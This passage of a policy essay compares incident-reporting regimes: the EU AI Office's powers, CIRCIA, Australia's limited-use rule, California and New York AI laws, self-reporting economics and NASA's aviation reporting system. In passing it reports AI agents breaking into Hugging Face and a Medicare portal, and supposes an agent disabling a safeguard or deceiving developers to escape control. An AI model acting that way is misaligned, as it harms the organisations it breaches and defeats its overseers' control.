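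In October, the EU AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer became public. The office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Supporters of enforcement have such cases in mind, since a body without powers could only have asked the companies again.

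The office can also learn about a company from other people. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints, which must concern rules that the office itself enforces, as CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains. A third channel lets businesses that build products on someone else's model report that the developer has neglected its duties on documentation, copyright, cybersecurity or incident reporting. An employee who knows that managers left something out of an incident report can therefore tell an authority that can demand the missing documents.

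So far the office has preferred compliance dialogues. It intends to continue them and to use its formal powers where they fail. Christoph points to how the Commission enforced its law on large online platforms. It quickly opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta but fined nobody in the first year. Christoph thinks the platforms took the law more seriously once they saw officials investigating. This is one observer's interpretation, and the team enforcing the platform law had more staff than the office and years of experience with competition cases.

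### Capture and political pressure

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it regulates. Conditions in frontier AI seem to favor this, because there are only a few large developers and they employ many of the people who understand the technology. Officials may also hope to work for them later. Companies have more reason to lobby a body that can impose heavy fines, and their home governments have more reason to intervene. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences.

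Supporters of enforcement answer that a voluntary institute is easier for developers to capture, because it has to keep them willing to share their next model. A legal right of access would remove that pressure. Britain's institute was also drawn into politics despite having no powers, when the White House asked that new models be withheld from it.

But a right of access does not protect a body from pressure by its own government. ControlAI calls its proposed regulator independent but would place it under a government department. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also handles trade relations with Washington. Researchers and campaign groups seemed to have this pressure in mind when they urged the Commission's leaders in July to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes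 one of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November campaigners were still asking EU leaders to back full enforcement.

### Lawyers between the company and the body

There are already signs in Europe that companies will deal with an enforcer through their lawyers. The day after enforcement began, WSGR advised AI companies to set up procedures for answering the office, including legal review, and to check that their documents were consistent with one another. Earlier in the year, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked the Commission to strengthen companies' rights of defence and to protect the security of the models they hand over. These precautions are reasonable for anyone facing a fine of 3% of turnover, but they make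 conversations slower and more guarded.

Companies would involve lawyers anyway, because a company that has harmed someone can be sued whether or not the body it reports to can fine it. Ritchie's point about negligence claims applies to a purely advisory institute too. An enforcer can at least demand the original documents when it receives a carefully worded answer. Companies also do not always tell an enforcer as little as possible. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU that the Act may not have required. One report from a company under intense public scrutiny is weak evidence about what others would do.

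The power to demand documents works only when officials know what to ask for and somebody has written it down. An engineer's private doubt about a near miss may not appear in any document, and a company that expects to hand over its messages may tell staff to put less in writing. The whistleblower channel helps only if the engineer is willing to risk using it.

### Paying for experts

If Britain's institute became a regulator, its researchers would spend their days building cases and answering lawyers. Some who chose the institute's interesting work over better-paid jobs might leave. Levies like those the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested could fund higher salaries, but they would not make the casework more attractive.

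Supporters can cite the shortage as a reason to give the AI Safety Institute powers. When the Tony Blair Institute's paper appeared, the British government had set aside £400 million for the safety institute until the end of the decade and only £10 million to build AI skills at existing regulators. If the expertise is already at the safety institute, giving it powers may be quicker than recreating that expertise elsewhere.

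The AI Office's staffing offers only limited support for this. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Separate teams therefore do the two kinds of work even within one organisation. They can share information more easily than two agencies could, but the office still needs both sets of people. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Outside experts can help with evaluations, though Christoph warns that very few independent people are qualified to assess frontier models.

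### Judging its own work

A body that both tests and punishes may also become a poor judge of its own decisions. Suppose the AI Office spends months discussing safeguards with a developer and raises no objection, and the developer's model then helps someone attack a hospital. The office would have to investigate the developer, and an honest investigation might show that the office's own staff had missed the fault. The office could be tempted to blame the company for everything, or to go easy on it to avoid scrutiny of those earlier discussions.

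The company has some protection against unfair blame because it can see the file, answer the preliminary findings and go to court. The public has less protection against an office that is too lenient with a developer, because if the office never opens a case, there is no decision to challenge. Outside experts and complaints from other businesses might expose the leniency, but the office decides how to respond to them.

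Ritchie wants a regulator with strong powers but would not give them to the institute. Because companies might hold back information, Ritchie wants two separate bodies, with strict limits on what the institute may pass on.

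## The case for separate bodies linked by protected reporting

Ritchie's proposal belongs to a third view, which combines parts of the other two. Its supporters want the law to make reporting compulsory, send the reports to a body that helps, and restrict how they may be used, so that reports are candid and complete. A separate body would impose penalties and would have to find its own evidence.

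Under such a law, the water company would have to tell the national CSIRT about the break-in within a few days. The company could admit that a manager had put off replacing the appliance and that two weeks of alerts had gone unread, because the water regulator could not use the report against it. The CSIRT could then warn other water companies about both problems. The regulator could still inspect the company, read its maintenance records and fine it for what they showed.

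The company has to be able to rely on this promise. The confidentiality charter of Britain's High-Tech Crime Unit and the internal policies that Jakštas recommends both depend on an agency keeping its word. Supporters of protected reporting want the limits set in legislation so that a new director cannot quietly change them.

### The legal devices

The United States has a detailed law of this kind, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies in sectors such as energy, water and finance to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA does the work of a national CSIRT and cannot fine these companies for poor security.

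The act works mainly by restricting how governments can use reports. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* forbids federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate a company. A regulator that knew of the unread alerts only from the report could not fine the water company for them, but it could still use the report when writing security rules for the whole industry.

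A related rule bars anyone from using the report as evidence or demanding a copy in a lawsuit. The rule also covers drafts and notes "created for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting such report". It doesn't protect the company's ordinary records, such as the logs of the unread alerts. Those existed before anyone planned a report, so anyone with a legal right to see them still can.

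Legal privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential. A company that shows the advice to an outsider can lose that privilege, and its opponents in a lawsuit may then demand to see the advice. After a break-in, companies often have their lawyers hire the forensic investigators, hoping that privilege will cover the findings. Under CIRCIA, sending a report does not "constitute a waiver of any applicable privilege". Without that rule, a lawyer might remove from the report the investigators' account of how the attacker got in, which is the part other companies most need.

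Journalists and competitors can use freedom-of-information laws to obtain documents from government agencies, but CIRCIA makes the reports "exempt from disclosure" under the federal law and its state and local equivalents. CISA must also leave out the victim's name when it warns other companies or the public. The drawback is that the water company's customers could not learn from CISA that someone had broken in.

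If a company stays silent, the act, as codified in the U.S. Code, allows CISA's director to issue a subpoena "to compel disclosure of information the Director deems necessary" to establish whether an incident took place. If the company's response reveals facts that "may constitute grounds for a regulatory enforcement action or criminal prosecution", the director may refer them to the attorney general or a federal regulator, and the use restriction no longer applies to those facts.

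The last device is an exception for crime, which lets federal agencies use any report to investigate or prosecute "an offense arising out of a cyber incident". The exception is clearly aimed at attackers, but its wording does not exclude an offence by the company or its staff. Because the ban on using reports as evidence covers every trial, prosecutors could apparently follow up a lead from a report but not show the report to a jury. An older part of the U.S. Code (2024) also restricts the use of security information that companies share voluntarily, with an exception for criminal investigations.

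### How the American act would treat the water company

The water company would have to report within 72 hours of when it reasonably believed that a serious incident had occurred. CISA may not set an earlier deadline. If the company paid a ransom, it would have to report the payment within 24 hours. The U.S. Code also requires it to preserve relevant data and send updates until it has resolved the incident. A law firm or an incident-response company can file the report for it.

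CISA must then make the report available within 24 hours to the federal agencies responsible for the sector. For water, that is the Environmental Protection Agency, which also enforces drinking-water law. The American design therefore lets the regulator know about the incident but forbids it to act on the report.

If the company did not report an incident, CISA would need some other reason to suspect one, such as a news story. It would then ask the company about it, and an answer at this stage would receive the same protection as a report sent on time. After 72 hours without an adequate reply, the director could issue a subpoena. If the company ignored the subpoena, the attorney general could sue, and a court could punish the company for contempt.

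This gives a company that has hidden an incident a strong reason to disclose it once CISA asks, but much less reason to report it unprompted. The act sets no fine for a late report, although it lets CISA provide for other measures, such as excluding a company from government contracts. A company that expects CISA never to hear of an attack could stay silent and still claim the protection if a request came. CISA also cannot subpoena state or local government bodies, including the cities that own many American water systems.

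The reporting duties do not apply yet, because CISA must first set their start dates in a final rule. The act gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in spring 2024 but missed the deadline for the final rule. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security also disrupted the schedule.

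CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the law firm Wiley Rein told companies they had a final chance to press for changes. The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). CISA has meanwhile extended its existing form to collect more detail on attackers' techniques. More than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, it is still too early to know from experience whether companies report more fully under it.

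Legal protections for sharing can also expire. A separate American law shields companies from some lawsuits when they voluntarily share warnings about cyber threats. It remains in force under a temporary extension that ends on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. A company deciding whether to build a sharing programme cannot be sure that the law will still protect it once the programme is running.

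### Australia's limited-use rule

Australia's Parliament adopted a "limited use" rule in November 2024 that applies to two bodies that help companies during cyber incidents. They are the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also runs the national cyber security centre, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, an official who leads the government's response to major incidents.

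When a company volunteers information, both may use it to help the company recover, to warn others and for certain other purposes, such as national security. They may not use it, or pass it on, to investigate or punish the company for breaking a civil or regulatory law. The company keeps its legal privilege, and the information generally can't be used as evidence against it in court. The authorities can still investigate crimes.

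Morgus and colleagues warned in 2015 that companies would be wary of a response team inside an intelligence agency. Australia kept its team inside such an agency and tried to reassure companies with a law. The law addresses companies' fear of penalties but not their worry that an intelligence agency might want to keep a software flaw open for its own use.

The limited-use rule leaves the company liable for whatever it did wrong. Suppose the water company tells the directorate that a manager delayed replacing the appliance. The directorate cannot give that admission to a regulator for use in a penalty case, but the regulator can still use its own powers to demand the maintenance records, discover the delay and seek a penalty. A safe harbour, by contrast, would spare the company some or all of that penalty if it reported and met set conditions.

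Australia's limited-use rule also differs from CIRCIA in protecting what companies volunteer. Operators of critical infrastructure must separately report cyber incidents, within 12 hours in the most serious cases. The rule is meant to encourage companies to share more than those duties require. It provides only part of what supporters of protected reporting want, because they want the compulsory report itself to be protected.

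The same package of laws created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which studies serious incidents afterwards without assigning blame. The board can require a company to hand over documents, and limits on use also apply to these documents. But under the American act, a company that answers only after a subpoena can lose its protection. The rules differ because the American subpoena is used on companies that have broken their duty to report, while the Australian board tries to learn from companies that may have broken no duty.

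### State laws on AI incidents

No general American law requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the laws that might apply in particular cases. A company listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to disclose it if nobody has suffered harm and no data has leaked. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies largely decide how, when and what to report.

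Some states have started to fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

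California separates the emergency office, which receives reports, from the attorney general, who can seek penalties. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests but, unlike CIRCIA, doesn't restrict how the government can use them. The emergency office can pass a report to other state agencies, and the law doesn't stop the attorney general from building a case on it. A developer's lawyers would have to treat any report to the office as a report to the attorney general too.

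New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Under the version the governor and legislators agreed on, large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has a long record of enforcement. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

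The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. Most of the events that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Californian officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. A use restriction would have made no difference there, because the law did not require a report.

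### Australia's planned AI regulator

In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would set up an AI safety regulator. It was responding to an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare statistics portal in June, which OpenAI did not disclose to the government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department, would test the models.

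Much of the plan is undecided. The government had not said how large the penalties would be and intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. Splitting the work between a regulator and an institute makes it harder to find enough of them.

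The plan separates testing from punishment but may leave reporting and punishment with the same body. White writes in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would notify the regulator itself, while other accounts mention only notice to the government. If the notices go straight to the regulator, it will be able to fine companies for what they admit in them.

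A government review of the Medicare incident gives some support to protected reporting. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct", but it also described close cooperation with industry as the foundation of Australia's approach to cyber security. It recommended considering compulsory AI safety reporting with deadlines.

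The review also recommended exploring ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protecting disclosures by AI developers and others in a way "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but on this one it has committed only to exploring the options.

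Another recommendation could undermine such a protection. The review asked officials to consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI models from doing harm, where harm results. The existing limited-use rule does not block criminal investigations. If Parliament copied that exception and created the offence, a developer that reported a harmful escape by one of its agents could give investigators a lead against itself. Its lawyers would then be as cautious as if there were no protection. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the offence to extreme cases or by extending the protection to cover it, but extending the protection would weaken the offence.

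### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI thinks existing rules in the EU and the American states are failing to bring AI incidents to light or spread their lessons. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the findings with other developers. Authorities can therefore receive a report without other companies learning how to avoid the same mistake.

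Two of GovAI's recommendations would extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use, before any customer has access. Several of the 2026 incidents began in test environments, which a law written for products on sale might not cover.

To preserve evidence, developers would have to keep specified data, as CIRCIA will require of infrastructure companies. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose agent carried out an action. Without them, a company that finds an unknown agent on its network may not know which developer to ask, and a regulator may not know whom to investigate.

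GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check that they had done so, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. A body that only collects reports could not do all of this, because investigators would need legal access to the developer's records and staff, though not necessarily the power to fine it.

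GovAI's remaining recommendation, its sixth, is to pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent got out of a test environment and into another company's network because an engineer had left a connection open. Under a use restriction, a regulator that found the open connection through its own inspection could still fine the developer. Under a safe harbour, the developer might escape the fine if it reported within a day, kept the logs and closed the connection.

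A safe harbour gives the company's lawyers more certainty than a use restriction does, because they no longer have to guess whether a regulator could discover the same facts another way. But the regulator gives up a penalty that the company may deserve, so the conditions matter. A safe harbour could, for instance, exclude deliberate or repeated violations, and could still allow the company whose network the agent entered to sue. Aviation regulators have long offered conditional immunity to people who file reports.

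Trying this as a pilot is sensible, because nobody knows how AI developers would respond. The results may be hard to interpret, though, because there are only a few frontier AI developers and a rise in reports could reflect more capable agents causing more incidents. A useful pilot would assess the content of reports as well as their number, for example by checking whether an independent investigation later found something important that the developer had left out.

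### Whether protection shields the guilty

The American and Australian rules don't cancel a company's liability, and they leave its ordinary records within reach of regulators. Those records could also support a lawsuit by a hospital that lost its water supply. Critics object that a careless company could escape punishment by admitting its failures to the body that helps it, but the rules are too narrow to guarantee that.

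A company might still escape punishment because nobody else finds out. The enforcer needs inspectors, whistleblowers, complaints from other businesses or press reports. If a state protects the reports but gives the enforcer too little money to investigate on its own, the use restriction will work much like an amnesty.

This is harder with AI developers. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that agents had breached, government testers and the developers themselves. An enforcer could use most of the same sources when an agent enters somebody else's system. But if an agent switches off a safeguard inside the developer's own network and an engineer stops it in time, outsiders may never find out. The helping body would want very much to know about such a near miss, but the enforcer would probably not discover it on its own.

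Supporters can reply that without protection the enforcer would probably not hear of an incident either, so protection does not prevent a penalty that would otherwise have been imposed. That argument is persuasive for a single near miss but weaker for a developer that reports the same failure every month and never fixes it. GovAI's proposal to follow up on repairs would help, and a law could also withdraw protection from a company that ignored an agreed plan.

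Companies have the opposite complaint, that narrow protections leave them exposed, because a regulator can use a report to decide where to look. CIRCIA's ban seems to cover an inspection prompted by a report, but the water company would struggle to prove why the inspectors came. American criminal law has a stricter rule for compelled testimony. Prosecutors who later charge a witness compelled to testify under a grant of immunity must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. A similar rule for incident reports would reassure companies, but it would also let them contest almost every penalty that followed a report.

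### Duplicate reports

Another objection is that compulsory reporting takes people away from the emergency. In the first three days after a break-in, the staff who can explain the attack are also the ones trying to stop it. If the water company has to fill in separate forms for the CSIRT, the water regulator, the privacy authority and the stock market, the protected report gives those staff even more to do.

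CIRCIA is meant to limit duplicate reporting. A federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. A company that already has to report substantially similar information to another federal agency, on a similar timetable, need not report to CISA as well. That exemption applies only once CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to share the reports, and it does not remove any duties under state law.

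The act also created a council to make federal requirements consistent. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The time this saves will depend on agreements between agencies as well as on the rule.

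A company can save time by filing one report that satisfies both CISA and its regulator, but the regulator can then use that report for enforcement. If the water company reports to its regulator and the regulator forwards the report to CISA, the regulator did not learn the facts solely through CISA, so it may use them. If the company reports to CISA instead, the act lifts the use restriction for any regulator that expressly accepts that report as meeting its own reporting requirement.

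A legislature could reduce the conflict by splitting the report in two. The company would send every authority a short notice with basic facts such as the time of the attack and the systems affected, and the regulator could act on it. The fuller account of what went wrong, including the unread alerts and the postponed replacement, would go only to the CSIRT and carry the protection. The company would still have to write two documents, but it could leave the longer one until the pumps were safe.

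## Whether the threat of penalties reduces reporting

The dispute over enforcement powers is partly about how penalties affect reporting. Fines for poor security discourage organizations from reporting incidents, but fines for concealment encourage them to report, so the net effect depends largely on how likely outsiders are to discover the incident anyway.

### A company's decision to report

Suppose the water company has found the intruder and nobody outside knows yet. Its decision depends on four amounts:

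- L is the cost that reporting brings, such as fines, lawsuits, lost customers and staff time.
- B is the value of the help it receives in return.
- p is the chance that outsiders find out even if it stays silent.
- S is the total cost of being caught concealing the incident, including any penalty for the original failure.

A company that cares only about money will report if L − B ≤ p × S, where L − B is the net cost of reporting, p is the chance of discovery, and p × S is the expected cost of silence. It therefore reports when the chance of discovery is at least (L − B) ÷ S. The figures below are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

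| Situation | L | B | S | Company reports if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 1 | 20 | 0.15 |
| A use restriction protects the report | 1.5 | 1 | 20 | 0.025 |
| Higher fines for both poor security and concealment | 10 | 1 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Higher fine for concealment only | 4 | 1 | 30 | 0.10 |

In the starting case, reporting costs the company $3 million after subtracting the value of the help it receives, so it reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 15%. A use restriction removes most of the legal cost and lowers this threshold to 2.5%. Higher fines for both failings raise it from 15% to 30%, because they add more to the cost of reporting than to the expected cost of silence. The state would then have to raise S to $60 million to bring the threshold back to 15%. Raising only the fine for concealment makes the company more willing to report.

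Tougher enforcement can also raise p, the chance of discovery. If inspections increase p from 10% to 35%, the company reports despite the higher fines. At 10%, it would have stayed silent even in the starting case. An advisory body can lower L and raise B, but it cannot send inspectors. It relies on employees, customers and journalists to expose what a company hides, so p stays low for anything that happens entirely inside the company.

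Near misses are the incidents least likely to be discovered, so a body that wants to hear about them has to make reporting almost free. If a firewall blocked the attacker and only two engineers know, p might be 1%. With S at $20 million, silence then has an expected cost of only $200,000. Adding $1 million to the penalty for concealment raises that by $10,000, while taking $1 million off the cost of reporting improves the case for reporting by the full $1 million. Even the use restriction in the table would not be enough, since it leaves reporting with a net cost of $500,000, which is more than the expected cost of silence. A near miss usually costs less to admit than a break-in because it has no victims who could sue, but the company also needs less help with it.

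The same reasoning applies to each fact in a report. The water company might disclose the break-in because the hospital is likely to trace its own trouble to the same appliance. It might still leave out the unread alerts, because outsiders are much less likely to discover them.

Real companies don't know these amounts precisely, and the manager who put off replacing the appliance may care more about keeping a job than about the company's total costs. The inequality shows whether each power encourages or discourages reporting, but estimating the size of the effect requires evidence.

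### What two economic models add

Economists have studied the more general problem of getting offenders to report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, imagine an authority that examines a random share of people and punishes those who have caused harm. Anyone who confesses before being examined pays a smaller penalty and avoids the examination. An offender confesses if the smaller penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of examination.

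The authority can set the penalty for confessing equal to the expected penalty for staying silent. If the full penalty is $20 million and the chance of examination is 15%, a company that confesses would pay $3 million. Because the company expects to lose the same amount either way, the discount does not make it more willing to cause harm. It does reduce the authority's work. If the authority would have examined 150 of 1,000 companies, and 200 guilty ones now confess, it can examine 15% of the remaining 800, which is 120. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they can replace a small chance of a large penalty with a certain but smaller one. The result still holds when the harm is accidental, such as a chemical leak at a factory that took precautions against it.

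This is good theoretical support for letting one body receive reports and impose penalties, because companies will report to an enforcer if doing so reduces the penalty enough. It is also an argument against a complete amnesty, since companies would have less reason to be careful if they could avoid any penalty for harm by reporting it. For near misses, though, the same formula gives almost full protection. If a near miss has a 1% chance of being discovered and the penalty is $20 million, a company would pay at most $200,000 to confess.

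The discount should also depend on timing. Kaplow and Shavell think someone who confesses when the police have little evidence should get a much larger reduction than someone who waits until they have a lot. By that reasoning, CIRCIA is too generous to a company that stays silent until CISA asks about the incident.

In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, everyone who causes harm confesses, but in practice not everyone does. They suggest that real discounts may be too small, and that some people underestimate the risk of being caught, some know it is low, and some do not know they have broken a rule. Their calculation counts mainly the savings in enforcement, and they mention only in a footnote that an early report of a toxic spill can help limit the damage. Early warning is the main reason a CSIRT wants reports, so a state might reasonably offer a larger discount than their formula implies.

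Laube and Böhme (2015) apply similar reasoning to cyber security in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*. They model two identical firms whose networks are connected, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. An authority uses the reports to help other firms protect themselves. It also audits firms at random and fines those with unreported breaches.

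Reporting an incident has a disclosure cost, such as lost customers and paperwork. A firm that does not report avoids this cost unless an audit exposes the incident, in which case it bears the disclosure cost and a fine. It therefore reports only if the chance of an audit is at least the disclosure cost divided by the sum of the disclosure cost and the fine. This is the earlier inequality with B set to zero, because a firm's report helps only others. Without that $1 million of help, the water company's threshold in the starting case would rise from 15% to 20%.

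If the authority never audits anyone, no fine is large enough to make firms report. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the authority has to audit half of them. Laube and Böhme applied this to Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, and calculated that the authority would have to audit 40,000 of them. By the same formula, a fine nine times the disclosure cost would reduce that number to 8,000.

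Larger fines would also punish firms that never noticed a breach, because an audit cannot distinguish them from firms that hid one. Laube and Böhme assume in their examples that a firm's monitoring misses 20% of breaches, while an audit finds them all. Too many audits could push firms to spend more on security than the protection is worth. In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, they consider how compulsory sharing may shift spending from preventing breaches to detecting them.

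The researchers conclude that compulsory reporting is most worthwhile when breaches spread easily, disclosure is cheap, monitoring is reliable and the authority turns reports into useful advice. They found no empirical evidence for optimistic assumptions about that advice. Their audit figures probably overstate the work an enforcer needs to do, since real inspectors do not choose firms at random and can follow up a news story or a whistleblower's complaint. The model also assumes that a firm either files a report or does not, so it does not cover incomplete reports, such as one that leaves out the unread alerts.

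### How American pilots came to report to NASA

Aviation has tested some of this in practice. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

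The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the safety rules and can fine pilots or suspend their licences. In spring 1975, it set up a reporting programme. According to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the agency promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. It also offered to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a reported incident, except in cases of crime, accidents, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

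Pilots did not trust the offer. Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's later reporting system, told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association that the FAA had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the one to receive the information.

*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a scheme the FAA ran from 1968 to 1971 for reporting near misses between aircraft. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme. Many in aviation also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. The collapse suggests that removing protection can stop people reporting. However, the account comes from congressional witnesses who wanted to keep immunity in the later system, and it gives no figures.

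The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to take over. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA began receiving reports on 15 April 1976.

A report to NASA first goes to a reviewer, who checks it for crimes, accidents and urgent dangers. An analyst may phone the pilot for more detail. The analyst then removes names and other identifying details from the report, and mails the pilot the date-stamped part of the form that identifies them. In the early years NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours and destroyed the original report after 45 days. When several reports point to the same hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or another body that can fix it. For example, after two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had sent them towards high ground at 3,500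 feet, the FAA changed its procedures there.

NASA's system comes with two kinds of protection. One is a use restriction, which the FAA wrote into its regulations in 1979. It bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement. The other works like a safe harbour. If the FAA learns of a violation from someone else, it may record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that four conditions are met. Reynard gives them as they stood in the mid-1990s:

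- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days.

Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA forwards them, with the sender's name, to the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The system therefore mainly covers near misses and mistakes that caused no serious damage. These are the events least likely to be discovered otherwise, so protection should matter most for them.

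### What the report numbers show

The system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter under NASA. Eisenbraun relays testimony that volume rose about tenfold when the system moved from the FAA to NASA. That is hard to reconcile with Connell's figure of zero, unless some reports reached the FAA after the first six months, but in both accounts the FAA had received very few. By 1979 NASA was getting more than 5,000 reports a year, while the system's designers had expected 2,000.

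The number of reports kept growing long after the move. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) put the annual total at 32,000. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. In April 2026 NASA said it generally received more than 10,000 a month and had passed 2.3 million in total, although it had received 8,846 that February.

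The FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975, so the waiver alone cannot explain the jump in reports in 1976. The change in who received the reports looks more important, but several other things changed at the same time. The FAA persuaded the main aviation organisations, most of which had opposed its own programme, to recommend the new one to their members. In return, the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database. NASA also set up an advisory group that included pilots and controllers, and its researchers had their own interest in studying human error.

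NASA also showed people that it used their reports. It issued 130 alerts in the first quarter and later started a monthly newsletter. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. A regulator could do the same, so some of NASA's success may not have been due to its lack of enforcement powers.

The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, although the protections had not changed. NASA (2021) attributed the drop to fewer flights during the pandemic. Much of the growth since 1976 may also reflect more traffic and greater awareness of the system.

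Nobody knows what share of incidents goes unreported. The FAA warns that reports cover only some incidents, and that people vary in their awareness of the system and their motives for reporting. The content of the reports is better evidence than their number. Reynard found that people admitted or described human error in more than 70% of reports. A regulator's lawyers would find such details useful, and a cautious pilot would normally leave them out.

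### The fight over immunity in 1979

In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver of penalties while keeping reports anonymous. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had been unable to take another 116 because of immunity. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Bond also said the FAA had learned little from the reports.

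Aviation groups replied that the abuses were few and that none had involved an accident or injury. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, calculated that in about 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether someone had filed a report. Even without those cases, immunity prevented a substantial number of penalties.

A compromise narrowed the waiver in July 1979. Until then, one report had protected everyone involved in an incident. Afterwards it protected only the person who filed it, and only if that person had no earlier violation since the programme began. The FAA could also complete its investigation and put a violation on the pilot's record. A later version of the waiver counted only earlier violations from the previous five years.

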